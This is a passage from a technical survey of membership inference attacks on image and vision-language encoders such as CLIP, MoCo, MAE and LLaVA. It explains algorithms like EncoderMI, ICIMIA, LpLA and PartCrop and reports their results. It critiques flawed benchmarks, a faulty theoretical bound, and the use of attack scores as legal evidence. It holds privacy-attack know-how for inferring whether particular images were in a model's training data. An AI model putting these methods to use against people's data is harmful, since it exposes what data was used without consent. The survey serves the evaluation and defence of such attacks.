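The attacker first measures the loss and gradient length of pairs that cannot have been in the training data, and computes the mean and standard deviation of each. For each pair in a large unlabelled pool, the attacker then computes how many standard deviations its loss and gradient length fall below those means, and averages the two numbers. Pairs with a high average become presumed members. A logistic regression (a simple classifier that weights its inputs and adds them up) learns to separate them from the known non-members using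 only loss and gradient length. The classifier can learn less about LAION's style from these two inputs than the weakly supervised attack can from whole embeddings, but it still scored 0.888 on the mismatched test.

On matched data, the attack caught 1.75% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. If 100 of 10,000 candidate images were members, it would flag about 2 members and 99 non-members.

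Gomez describes it as a white-box attack, but the formula contains only embeddings and the temperature. Anyone who can get embeddings for images and captions could therefore compute it after learning or guessing the temperature.

### Does the theory explain the decline?

Gomez explains the decline using the bound given earlier, which limits the average similarity gap $\Delta_N$ between members and non-members to at most order *T*/*N* for *T* passes over *N* pairs. If similarities are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the AUC is $\Phi(\Delta_N/(\sqrt2\,\sigma))$, so it should approach 0.5 as *N* grows. This argument has serious problems, but the measured decline does not depend on it.

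The proof sketch supposes that each pass makes a single update, using the average gradient over the whole dataset:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the weights after *k* passes and $\eta$ is the step size. If no pair's gradient is longer than $2L/\tau$, one pair can move the weights by at most $2\eta L/(\tau N)$ per pass, or $2\eta TL/(\tau N)$ over all of training. The sketch wrongly uses this second figure as a limit on how far the weights move in total. All *N* pairs move the weights, so the total limit is $2\eta TL/\tau$, which does not shrink with *N*. If the sketch were right, a model trained on 400 million pairs could move only a hundredth as far from its random starting weights as one trained on 4 million.

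The sketch also assumes that training does not change the average similarity of non-members. If this were true of a CLIP model, the model could not match new photographs with their captions.

The comparison that matters is between two models whose training sets differ in a single item. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, analysed this case for ordinary training methods. The two runs make the same updates except when the differing item comes up. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and the steps are small enough, the shared updates do not push the runs apart. The expected distance between the final weights is then at most

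$$\frac{2G}{N}\sum_{t}\alpha_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the size of step *t* and *G* the greatest length of any item's gradient. With one step per pass, the sum is $\eta T$ and the limit does have order *T*/*N*. Gomez's idea would work in that setting.

Gomez's models, however, trained on batches of 8,192 pairs. Each pair has a weight of 1/8,192 in its batch, whatever the size of the dataset, and appears once per pass. Over *T* passes, its direct contributions can add up to $2\eta TL/(\tau B)$, where *B* is the batch size. This total does not depend on *N*. In the formula from Hardt and colleagues, the number of steps grows in proportion to *N* and cancels the 1/*N* in front. Gomez's claim that batches change only the constants does not hold, because a pass contains *N*/*B* updates, about 490 for the smallest model and 49,000 for the largest.

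The real gap can shrink even if its upper limit stays flat, because later updates may gradually weaken the effect of any one pair. Hardt and colleagues prove something like this for strongly convex losses, where every update brings the two runs closer by a fixed proportion. The limit then falls as 1/*N* however long training lasts. This is only an analogy for CLIP, because its loss is not convex and a pair's loss also depends on the other pairs in its batch. Their result for non-convex losses requires step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/*t*, and Gomez used a different schedule.

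The fit to the data is also weaker than it looks. Gomez plots the measured gap against 1/*N* on logarithmic axes and finds a slope of 0.99, where the theory predicts 1. The line passes through only three points. The AUCs can be turned back into gaps with the formula above, assuming that $\sigma$ is the same for all three models:

| Training pairs | Measured AUC | Gap implied by the AUC | Gap if it scales as 1/*N* from 40 million | AUC that would follow |
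|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0.941 | 2.21σ | 4.51σ | 0.999 |
| 40 million | 0.625 | 0.45σ | 0.45σ | 0.625 |
| 400 million | 0.511 | 0.039σ | 0.045σ | 0.513 |

The implied gap shrinks about 5-fold and then 12-fold, while the theory's scaling gives 10-fold both times. The two could agree if similarities were about twice as spread out in the smallest model as in the middle one. Gomez estimated $\sigma$ only on the 40-million model, so this is possible, but the claim that the theory "quantitatively predicts" the decline is too strong. The number of passes was 32 throughout, so the experiment did not test how the gap depends on *T* in *T*/*N*.

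### Other image benchmarks have the same flaw

Much of the other work on images uses VL-MIA, a set of benchmarks for vision-language models, which take images as input and answer in text. One part compares training photographs with photographs that appeared on Flickr after the models' training. Another compares training images with images from the generator DALL-E.

*FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) audited these sets with blind classifiers, which have no access to a model. A simple classifier given standard image measurements, such as local texture patterns and the frequencies present in the image, reached an AUC of 0.986 to 0.993 on three versions of the Flickr set and 0.999 on the DALL-E set. The best published attacks the paper lists, which did have access to a model, reached 0.942 on the Flickr set and 0.840 on the DALL-E set.

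On LAION-MI, by contrast, their classifier found only 1.11% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, which is close to guessing. Das and colleagues had found 8.9% using the captions. LAION-MI may therefore be a reasonable test for attacks that use only the image, but a poor one for attacks that also use the caption.

A blind classifier can expose a mismatch, but failing to find one does not prove that there is none. Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLVLM-MIA*, ran a similar audit with embeddings from DINOv2, a model trained on images without text. They got 0.949 on the Flickr set but only 0.729 on the DALL-E set. Emelyanov and colleagues' simpler measurements separated members from non-members in the DALL-E set almost perfectly, so an audit using only DINOv2 would have badly underestimated the mismatch.

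Miyamoto and colleagues then built a better-matched test of 6,000 images for a vision-language model whose training data is entirely public. One third of the test covers the training data of the model's image encoder, an OpenCLIP model trained on about 2.3 billion LAION pairs. The non-members in that part come from another web collection of about the same period. The blind AUC was 0.515 to 0.583 across the three parts, and ten versions of existing attacks scored between 0.407 and 0.527. With 2,000 images per part, the lowest scores are too far below 0.5 to be due to chance. They occur in the part with the highest blind AUC, so they may reflect a remaining mismatch that works against the attacks. The attacks use the model's output probabilities for text, so these results do not rule out a stronger signal in the encoder's embeddings.

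Flawed tests are still in use. *AutoMIA* (2026) evaluates its attacks on VL-MIA. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) introduces a test that compares LAION images with Flickr images released after 1 January 2025.

### Correcting a mismatch afterwards

Most developers do not set aside a random part of their collection, so matched data is not always available. A model saved during its first pass through the data can help. *CheckMIABench* (2026) takes a language model saved at that stage and compares items it had already been trained on with items it had not yet reached. A blind word-count classifier scored 0.505 on the two groups. The same method should work for CLIP, but it would measure the effect of training on a pair once, and CLIP models are often trained on each pair 32 times.

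Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, correct statistically for the mismatch between members and non-members. They treat membership like a medical treatment whose effect has to be estimated without a randomised trial. The effect is how much higher the attack's score for an item is when the item was in the training set than it would have been otherwise. Comparing members with non-members directly gives a biased estimate if the two groups differ in other ways, just as comparing patients who chose a drug with those who did not can mislead.

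The remedy is to reweight the non-members until they resemble the members. A classifier that never queries the target model estimates $\pi(x)$, the probability that an item with features *x* is a member. Each non-member then counts with weight

$$\frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}$$

Even and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They made 90% of the members clean images and 10% noisy ones, and reversed the proportions for non-members. With equal numbers in each group, a clean image has a 90% chance of being a member, so every clean non-member gets a weight of 9 and every noisy one a weight of 1/9. After weighting, the non-members are also 90% clean. The attack's AUC was about 0.72 before weighting and 0.63 after, compared with about 0.65 on properly matched data.

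The method needs overlap, meaning that every kind of member must also occur among the non-members. Ko and colleagues' LAION test is unpromising because a blind classifier recognises 96% of its members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. Most members therefore have few counterparts among the non-members, and the result would depend on a handful of non-members with very large weights. The classifier must also capture every relevant difference between the groups, which nobody can verify from the data alone.

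### Why a high score cannot prove training

Suppose that a photographer runs a good attack on a commercial encoder, and that a portrait gets a very high score. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this would still not be convincing evidence in court. The photographer would have to show that such a score is unlikely if the developer did not train on the portrait. For an attack with score *s* and threshold $\kappa$, that means a low value of

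$$\text{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim\text{Train}(D_0)}\big[s(f,x)>\kappa\big]$$

where *x* is the portrait and $D_0$ the developer's training set without it. The probability runs over the models *f* that training on $D_0$ might have produced. To estimate it, the photographer would need the developer's data and training procedure, and enough computing power to train new models.

The usual substitute is to run the attack on other images that cannot be members and count how many it wrongly flags as members. Zhang, Das and colleagues point out that, even without distribution shift, this measures the false-positive rate across those images rather than for the image in question. If half of all models trained without the portrait gave it a high score, while every other non-member always got a low one, tests on other images would put the false-positive rate at 0, although the rate for the portrait would be 50%.

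Choosing comparison items from just before and just after the training cut-off reduces the shift but can mislabel items. Developers' stated cut-off dates can be wrong, and they may have collected a particular website years earlier, so that the supposed members were never in the data. The method also doesn't help the owner of an older photograph.

Another proposal is to compare the published work with the owner's unpublished versions. Publication biases this comparison because other people write about the published work or copy it. In an example from Zhang, Das and colleagues, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random, and a developer trains a model on web pages but none of her books. The model will still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to the rejected name "Leo Osborne", because many web pages mention Harry Potter. Similarly, a model might score a published photograph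 higher than unpublished frames from the same shoot because its training data included crops and imitations of the photograph from other sites.

This difficulty remains even with a matched benchmark such as CLIP-MIA-Bench, because the benchmark measures how often an attack errs on one model with known training data, and a commercial model may behave differently.

Two of the three remedies that Zhang, Das and colleagues propose, canaries and watermarks, require the owner to prepare before publishing. A canary is a random marker added to the work. The owner draws up *m* possible markers, publishes one chosen at random, and keeps the others private. Later the owner ranks all *m* by how strongly the model responds to them, and claims training only if the published one is among the top *k*. If the model never trained on the marker, its ranking cannot depend on which one the owner picked. At most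 *k* of the *m* markers can be in the top *k*, so

$$\text{FPR}\le\frac{k}{m}$$

This holds without any knowledge of the model or its data. A photographer could generate 1,000 random codes and put one in the portrait's alt text. If the published code ranked among CLIP's ten best matches for the portrait, the chance of a false accusation would be at most 1%. The code has to be meaningless so that it does not influence what other people publish.

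The guarantee covers only false accusations, and the test may often miss real training. In Gomez's largest model, an ordinary pair left a gap of 0.039 standard deviations. If each code left a trace that faint, an owner would need roughly 3,500 marked images for an even chance of detection at a 1% false-positive rate. A code in the caption could also lower the pair's CLIP similarity enough for a filter like LAION's to drop the pair. *RepoMark* (2025) pools evidence in this way for computer code. It adds up the ranks of the published versions across many files and provably limits false detections.

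Owners can also mark their images before release. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) describes a tool that adds a small amount of patterned noise, which makes a model more likely to memorise the images. It reports that an earlier marking method greatly underestimated its false detections, so a mark still needs a sound statistical test. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept watermarks as evidence when the owner generates them from a random key.

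Their remaining remedy is to make a generative model reproduce a long and distinctive part of the work, which is unlikely to happen by chance. This needs no preparation. An image encoder outputs only a vector, so someone who suspects that a search engine was trained on their work cannot use this method directly.

None of this affects experiments in which researchers train the model themselves, because they can train it with and without an item and measure false positives directly. Membership inference therefore remains a sound way to test defences. It can also help in choosing which cases to investigate. For their ImageAuditor attack on searched databases, Zhang and colleagues (a different group) recommend setting the threshold on known non-members from the same domain and treating conflicting results from repeated queries as inconclusive. They advise against basing an accusation on the attack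 alone.

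## Comparing the embeddings of altered copies of an image

The similarity attacks on CLIP need an image's original caption, so they cannot work on an encoder trained on images alone. An attacker without captions can instead alter the image, embed the altered copies and measure how far apart the embeddings are. Liu and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 with EncoderMI, the first membership inference attack on contrastive encoders.

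The idea comes from the way such encoders learn. Most of their experiments used MoCo (Momentum Contrast), a training method that needs only images. MoCo makes two randomly altered copies of each image. One copy goes through the encoder, which gives an embedding $q$. The other goes through a second encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the first, and gives an embedding $k$. The loss for the image is

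$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp(q\cdot k/\tau)}{\exp(q\cdot k/\tau)+\sum_{z\in\Gamma}\exp(q\cdot z/\tau)}$$

where all vectors have length 1 and $\Gamma$ is a queue of embeddings from earlier batches. This is CLIP's loss with a second copy of the image in the caption's place. Training pulls the copies of each training image together, so an overfitted encoder should place them closer together than the copies of an image it has never processed.

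Liu and colleagues extend the argument to CLIP. Training pulls the embedding of every cropped copy of an image towards that of the same caption, so the copies should also end up near each other. But this pull is much weaker. If two copies each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the caption, each is about 73° from it, and the copies could still be 145° apart. In practice, any good encoder gives similar embeddings to two crops of the same photograph, whether or not the photograph was in its training data.

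### The EncoderMI algorithm

The attacker splits a shadow dataset (images that do not overlap with the target's training data) in half, then trains a shadow encoder on one half and uses the other as known non-members. Unlike LiRA, EncoderMI relies on a general difference between members and non-members, so it needs only one shadow encoder.

For each shadow image $x$, the attacker makes $n$ altered copies $x^1,\dots,x^n$ with random crops, flips, colour changes and similar operations. The shadow encoder $h$ embeds them all, and the attacker computes the cosine similarity of every pair:

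$$M(x,h)=\{\cos(h(x^i),h(x^j)) : 1\le i<j\le n\}$$

An image with $n$ copies has $n(n-1)/2$ such pairs. Liu and colleagues used 10 copies, which give 45 similarities per image. The attacker trains a classifier on these similarities, labelled "member" or "non-member". To test a new image, the attacker makes copies of it in the same way, sends them to the target encoder and gives the resulting similarities to the classifier.

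Liu and colleagues tried three classifiers. The vector classifier sorts the similarities from high to low, because the copies are random and the original order carries no information, and passes them to a small neural network. The set classifier uses a network whose output does not depend on the order of its inputs. The threshold classifier compares the average similarity with a cut-off chosen to minimize mistakes on the shadow data.

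A small example with $n=3$ shows the difference. The numbers are invented. Suppose that the shadow data led to a cut-off of 0.89, and that the target encoder gives these similarities for three images:

| Image (invented) | Similarities, sorted | Average | Threshold classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 | 0.90 | member |
| B | 0.98, 0.86, 0.86 | 0.90 | member |
| C | 0.95, 0.84, 0.76 | 0.85 | non-member |

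Images A and B have the same average, so the threshold classifier cannot separate them. However, two of image B's copies have nearly identical embeddings, while the third copy's embedding is some distance away. If that pattern was more common among non-members in the shadow data, the vector classifier could learn it and classify B as a non-member.

### Results on small encoders

On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the vector classifier correctly classified 88.7% to 96.5% of images, depending on what the attacker knew about the target. Its accuracy was 94.1% when the attacker knew only the training algorithm, 93.0% when the attacker knew only the kind of training data, and 89.1% when the attacker knew only the architecture. On CIFAR-10, the vector classifier scored 86.2% to 91.4%, the threshold classifier 82.1% to 86.6%, and the set classifier 78.1% to 83.1%.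 The threshold classifier's scores show that a plain average keeps most of the information.

Even the best CIFAR-10 result would be a poor basis for an accusation. The attack found 93.5% of members, and 90.1% of the images it flagged were members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this means it wrongly flagged about 10% of non-members. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates were members, it would flag about 94 members and over 1,000 non-members.

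The evidence that these encoders leak membership is nevertheless good. For CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the members came from the dataset's training images and the non-members from its test images, so the two groups were similar. But the encoders had trained on only 10,000 images, 1,600 times each, while OpenAI's CLIP trained on 400 million images, 32 times each. Liu and colleagues found that the attack became more accurate as the training set shrank.

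The choice of alterations also affects the attack's accuracy. In one experiment, the attacker always used greyscale conversion, cropping, flipping and colour changes. The target encoder was first trained with only Gaussian blur as augmentation, and the researchers then added the attacker's four operations one at a time. The attack became more accurate as the overlap grew, because an encoder learns to ignore the alterations used in its training. The encoder's embeddings also became more useful for classification. When the attacker did not know the training algorithm, random cropping alone worked best.

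### The test on CLIP

Liu and colleagues also attacked the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP. OpenAI had not released the training data, so the researchers collected "potential members", images that might have been in it. Because OpenAI had gathered its images with a list of 500,000 popular search terms, the researchers searched Google for the 100 class names of CIFAR-100, such as "clock" and "bus", and kept ten images for each. They collected another 1,000 images from Flickr in the same way. Nobody knows how many of these images were in CLIP's training set.

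For non-members, Liu and colleagues downloaded 2,000 more images from each site, paired them at random, resized the two images in each pair to the same size and joined them into a composite that is very unlikely to have existed on the web. EncoderMI, with classifiers built from the earlier small shadow encoders, distinguished potential members from these composites with 66% to 75% accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that CLIP overfits its training data.

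The composites make that conclusion unreliable. A random crop of a joined picture may show mostly a clock in one copy and mostly a bus in the next. The embeddings of these copies then differ more than those of crops from an ordinary photograph, whether or not the encoder trained on either image. The test therefore makes the attack look more effective, even if CLIP has memorised nothing about its training images. Running the same comparison on an encoder that trained on neither group would show how much of the difference comes from joining the pictures.

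### The fall in caption similarity

Ko and colleagues combine altered copies with captions. Their augmentation-enhanced attack measures how much an image's similarity to its caption falls when the attacker alters the image. For a pair $(x,y)$ and an alteration $T_k$, the fall is

$$\Delta_k(x,y)=\cos\big(f_{\text{img}}(x),f_{\text{txt}}(y)\big)-\cos\big(f_{\text{img}}(T_k(x)),f_{\text{txt}}(y)\big)$$

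The attack adds the falls over all $K$ alterations to the original similarity:

$$\text{score}(x,y)=\cos\big(f_{\text{img}}(x),f_{\text{txt}}(y)\big)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k(x,y)$$

The attack classifies an image-caption pair as a member if its score is high, which happens when the pair matches well at first but much less well after the image is altered. Ko and colleagues chose this form of score because they had observed that altering an image reduces its similarity to its caption more for members than for non-members. Their alterations were resizing, cropping, rotation, colour changes, shifting and horizontal flipping.

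| Training set | Image encoder | AUC, similarity alone | AUC, with the falls | TPR at 1% FPR, similarity alone | TPR at 1% FPR, with the falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/32 | 0.746 | 0.763 | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/16 | 0.759 | 0.790 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LAION-400M | ViT-L/14 | 0.788 | 0.795 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| CC12M | ResNet-50 | 0.665 | 0.745 | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| CC12M | ResNet-101 | 0.685 | 0.731 | 3.6% | 9.3% |
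| CC12M | ViT-B/32 | 0.696 | 0.705 | 4.0% | 7.8% |

Using the falls improved every result, but most gains were small. The largest gain in AUC was 0.080, on the ResNet-50 trained on CC12M. The most useful alteration depended on the model. Rotation worked best and colour changes worst on the LAION models, but colour changes were among the best on the two CC12M ResNets. Ko and colleagues recommend combining all the alterations when the attacker has no reason to prefer one.

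### Blurring the image

*ICIMIA* is a simpler attack that uses one altered copy and no attack classifier. Wu, Lin and colleagues presented it in *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). They drew on EncoderMI and applied the attack to LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. LLaVA-1.5's image encoder comes from CLIP and outputs one vector for each small square patch of the image. Another module converts these vectors into inputs for a language model.

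The attacker damages the image slightly and compares each patch's vector before and after. If $e_i$ is the vector of patch $i$ in the original and $e_i'$ its vector in the damaged copy, the score over $N$ patches is

$$s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(e_i,e_i')$$

A high score indicates that the image was in the training data. Wu and colleagues reason that damaging an image changes its embedding less if the model has memorised the image, because the model can still recover details that the damage removed.

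The test used the Flickr part of VL-MIA, with 300 MSCOCO photographs as members and 300 later Flickr photographs as non-members. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, here a block of 5 by 5 pixels. With it, the AUC was 0.881 for the smaller LLaVA model and 0.878 for the larger. A blur that imitates camera movement gave 0.860 and 0.856. With heavy JPEG compression, the AUC was only 0.682 and 0.681, and the attack found about 6% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, where guessing would find 5%. A version for services that return only text compares the model's descriptions of the original and the blurred image, and reached an AUC of 0.652 on the smaller model.

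Wu and colleagues then took the vectors from the CLIP encoder, before the module that prepares them for the language model. The AUC with Gaussian blur rose slightly, to 0.885. But LLaVA's developers had frozen this encoder, so training LLaVA could not have changed the vectors it produces. The signal must therefore come from CLIP's earlier training or from the photographs themselves. They suggest that CLIP may have been trained on the MSCOCO images, and call for new benchmarks.

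The photographs alone could easily explain the result. Miyamoto and colleagues' blind classifier found 81.3% of the members of this Flickr set at a 5% false-positive rate, while Wu and colleagues' attack, which used the CLIP vectors, found 41.3% at the same rate. The comparison is not quite even, because the blind classifier learned from labelled examples and the blur score did not. How much blur changes an embedding also depends on how much fine detail the picture has.

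Wu and colleagues found direct evidence of this in pictures from DALL-E. When the images were damaged, the embeddings of these pictures often changed less than those of the photographs they imitated, whether or not the photographs were members. The attack fails on such data because many non-members look like members.

### Do members' embeddings move less or more?

EncoderMI and ICIMIA both assume that altering an image moves a member's embedding less than a non-member's. Ko and colleagues report that altering the image lowers a member's caption similarity more than a non-member's. These claims seem to conflict, because caption similarity can fall only if the embedding moves.

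Let $v$ be the embedding of the original image, $v'$ that of the altered copy and $t$ that of the caption, all with length 1. The fall in caption similarity is

$$t\cdot v-t\cdot v'=t\cdot(v-v')\le\|t\|\,\|v-v'\|=\|v-v'\|=\sqrt{2-2\,v\cdot v'}$$

The caption similarity therefore cannot fall by more than the distance the image embedding moves. If the copy has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, the embedding has moved 0.2, so the caption similarity can fall by at most 0.2. This limit is loose, since most caption similarities are only around 0.3.

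The direction of the movement matters too. The fall equals the distance moved times the cosine of the angle between $v-v'$ and $t$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member moves 0.20 and this cosine is 0.30, while a non-member moves 0.30 and its cosine is 0.10. The member's similarity falls by 0.06 and the non-member's by only 0.03, although the member moved less. The two claims can therefore both be true. (The inequality applies to the single embedding that CLIP compares with captions. ICIMIA uses the patch vectors, which are other outputs of the same encoder.)

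Members' higher starting similarity could produce the larger fall without any special response to the alteration. Let $c=v\cdot v'$, and write the altered embedding as $v'=c\,v+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,w$, where $w$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $v$. If the new component $w$ has nothing to do with the caption, so that $t\cdot w$ is zero on average, then the average fall is

$$t\cdot v-t\cdot v'=(1-c)\,(t\cdot v)$$

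For the same movement of the embedding, a pair with a higher starting similarity loses more similarity. Collections can differ in starting similarity for reasons other than the attacked model's training. On LAION-MI, where the members are training images of Stable Diffusion, Cha and colleagues measured an average CLIP similarity of 0.270 for members and 0.241 for non-members. With a gap of that size, members' embeddings could move about a tenth less than non-members', measured by $1-c$, and still show the larger fall in similarity.

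However, starting similarity cannot explain why adding the falls improved the attack. If every image had the same $c$ for a given alteration, the combined score would be the starting similarity multiplied by a constant. The pairs would stay in the same order, so the AUC would not change. The AUC gains of up to 0.080 therefore reflect some further difference between members and non-members.

The choice of alterations might produce that difference. CLIP's standard training only crops images. EncoderMI's overlap experiment suggests that a member's embedding should be stable under crops, while a rotated copy is new to the encoder. The original could then match its caption unusually well, and rotation would destroy that match. This fits the success of rotation on the LAION models, but not the failure of colour changes there, since standard CLIP training doesn't include colour changes either. It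 doesn't include blur, yet in Wu and colleagues' test the members' embeddings moved less under blur.

Differences between the test groups are a simpler explanation. Every CLIP result on either side of this disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of pictures: ordinary images with joined ones, MSCOCO photographs with later Flickr uploads, or LAION pairs with pairs from other collections. Rotation and blur can affect two collections differently even when the model has memorised nothing. On Gomez's matched data, adding the falls made almost no difference.

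In small encoders trained only on images, how far an image's embedding moves when the image is altered reveals membership, with members' embeddings moving less. For CLIP at web scale, the experiments do not settle whether members' embeddings move less or more than non-members'. Gomez's model trained on 4 million pairs would be good for measuring both quantities, because it leaks membership so strongly.

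### Reading the length of the embedding

Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, but the length can also carry information about membership. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, proposed an attack that uses only this length, which they call LpLA. It needs one query per image and no altered copies. The length is the p-norm of the embedding:

$$\|v\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

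With $p=2$, their default, this is the ordinary length. When they trained an encoder with MoCo-v2, non-members' embeddings were longer on average than members'. MoCo's loss depends only on the embeddings' directions, so the difference in length is a side effect of training.

The attacker collects the lengths for some known members and non-members, and fits a normal distribution to each group. The attacker then labels a new image a member if its length is more probable under the members' distribution. This can work better than a single cut-off because it also uses the spread of each group. Sun and colleagues suggest generating pictures of random pixels to use as non-members, though these differ from photographs in much more than membership.

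Sun and colleagues trained a classifier directly on the target's embeddings, and it often worked about as well as EncoderMI or better. The same idea did no better than guessing in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the classifier learned from a shadow encoder. Sun and colleagues' use of known members, which an attacker can rarely obtain, may also explain this difference. Two encoders trained separately do not assign the same meaning to the same position in the vector, so a rule learned on one may not work on the other.

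A search service can remove the length signal by scaling every embedding to length 1 before returning it. This scaling doesn't change the results of a cosine similarity search.

Sun and colleagues also asked whether better encoders leak more. They trained encoders with MoCo-v1, v2 and v3 on 20,000 images for 2,000 passes. MoCo-v2 uses stronger augmentation and adds a small network after the encoder during training. MoCo-v3 changes that network again and replaces the queue with the other images in the batch. As a measure of quality, they classified each test image by its 20 nearest neighbours among the embeddings. The results on CIFAR-100 were:

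| Encoder | Training method | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | EncoderMI accuracy | Accuracy of a classifier on the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | MoCo-v1 | 42.7% | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-18 | MoCo-v2 | 52.3% | 59.2% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18 | MoCo-v3 | 52.1% | 74.7% | 75.5% |
| ViT-Small | MoCo-v1 | 41.6% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| ViT-Small | MoCo-v2 | 50.9% | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| ViT-Small | MoCo-v3 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 78.8% |

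On a larger ResNet-50, the length attack's accuracy rose from 49.6% with MoCo-v1 to 76.5% with v2 and 96.8% with v3. Better features can come with more leakage, but the link is looser than Sun and colleagues suggest when they conclude that encoders lose privacy as they become more useful. The ResNet-18 leaked much more with v3 than with v2, although its embeddings were no better, and the ViT-Small improved by nine points from v1 to v2 without leaking any more. The training method therefore seems to matter in its own right.

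The paper also reports true-positive rates at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but these appear to come from the attacks' yes-or-no answers rather than from a strict threshold, so they don't show how many members the attacks would find with few false alarms. For EncoderMI on the ResNet-18 trained with MoCo-v3, 74.4% of the flagged images were members. Since the test used equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack's true-positive rate was 0.744/0.256, or 2.91, times its false-positive rate. Multiplying 0.1% by 2.91 gives 0.291%, which is exactly the reported rate. The other rates for these six encoders follow the same rule to within rounding.

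The MoCo-v1 results are also hard to reconcile with earlier work. EncoderMI scored 49.4% on Sun and colleagues' MoCo-v1 encoder for CIFAR-10, whereas Liu and colleagues scored 91.4% with the same method and dataset. Sun and colleagues used twice as many training images and a larger network. More training images weaken the attack, but doubling them probably does not explain a fall from 91% to chance level. If some other detail of the set-up made the MoCo-v1 encoders unusually hard to attack, that detail would account for part of the apparent rise from v1 to v3.

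The order of v2 and v3 was reversed on the encoders that MoCo's developers released, where the length attack's best accuracy was 77.9% for v2 and 67.4% for v3. The v2 encoder had trained for 800 passes and the v3 encoder for only 300, which may explain some of the difference. The test also used ImageNet training photographs as members and CIFAR-100's 32-by-32-pixel images as non-members, so the attack may have detected the difference between the two datasets. ImageNet's validation photographs would have been a fairer choice of non-members.

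## Cropping, masking and optimised changes to the image

EncoderMI, from Liu and colleagues, compares randomly altered copies of an image. Other attacks hide most of the image, add something to it, or build a new image from it before reading the model's response. The argument for hiding most of the image is that a good encoder handles a complete photograph well whether or not the photograph was in its training data. A fragment contains less information, so anything the model retained from training should make more difference to the result.

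Many encoders also learn from parts of images. In contrastive learning, the random crops often show only part of an object. In masked image modelling, the model reconstructs randomly hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. *Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning* describes contrastive learning as a part-to-whole task and masked image modelling as a part-to-part task. An attack that uses parts of images might therefore work on both kinds of encoder.

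### Comparing crops with the whole image

*A Unified Membership Inference Method for Visual Self-supervised Encoder via Part-aware Capability* (Zhu, Zha and colleagues, 2024) presents such an attack, called PartCrop. The attacker gives the encoder the whole image and keeps the resulting feature map, which contains one vector for each of $N$ positions in the image. The attacker then takes 128 random crops, each covering 8% to 20% of the image, and gets one vector for each crop.

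Let $p$ be the vector of a crop and $x_j$ the vector at position $j$ of the whole image. Their similarity is the inner product $s_j=x_j\cdot p$. PartCrop turns the $N$ similarities into shares that add up to 1, as CLIP's loss does, and measures how far these shares are from being equal. The measure is the KL divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions. Written out in terms of the similarities, it is

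$$e=\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_j)\Big)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j$$

This number is zero if the crop matches every position equally well. When the similarities differ only slightly, it is about half their variance. PartCrop also compares the shares with a randomly generated Gaussian distribution, which gives a second number per crop. The attacker sorts the numbers and passes all 256 to a small neural network trained to tell members from non-members.

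Zhu and colleagues expected members to produce more uneven similarities. They cropped a chair seat and a dog's muzzle by hand, and found that the similarities fell off more steeply in training images than in test images. Two objects are little evidence, but the full attack beat guessing on all nine encoders in the main test. These were MAE, which uses masked image modelling, and the contrastive methods DINO and MoCo, each trained on three datasets:

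| Training method | CIFAR-10: EncoderMI | CIFAR-10: PartCrop | CIFAR-100: EncoderMI | CIFAR-100: PartCrop | Tiny-ImageNet: EncoderMI | Tiny-ImageNet: PartCrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 53.2% | 57.7% | 51.7% | 58.4% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| DINO | 66.4% | 59.1% | 55.5% | 60.6% | 63.9% | 56.1% |
| MoCo | 60.8% | 78.8% | 57.3% | 77.2% | 62.3% | 73.8% |

(The figures are accuracies, where guessing gives 50%.)

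The members came from each dataset's training images and the non-members from its test images, so the two groups were well matched. PartCrop did better than EncoderMI in seven of the nine cases, but its accuracy would still be poor for an auditor. Against MoCo on CIFAR-100, it found 68% of members and wrongly flagged more than 13% of non-members. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 candidates were members, it would flag 68 members and more than 1,300 non-members.

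PartCrop is meant to work without knowledge of the training method because the attacker does not have to copy the developers' augmentations. On CIFAR-100, it also beat EncoderMI on encoders from five other training methods, with accuracies of 55% to 69%. But in these tests the attacker knew half of the training images, and so could train the attack network directly on the target's responses to known members. That knowledge is usually harder to get than knowledge of the training method.

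Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the attack network on one dataset and uses it against an encoder trained on another. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 79%, and was below 58% in 15 of the 18 tests. The attacker's own encoder apparently still used the same training method as the target. A fairer test of the claim would be to train the attack network on MoCo, for example, and use it against MAE.

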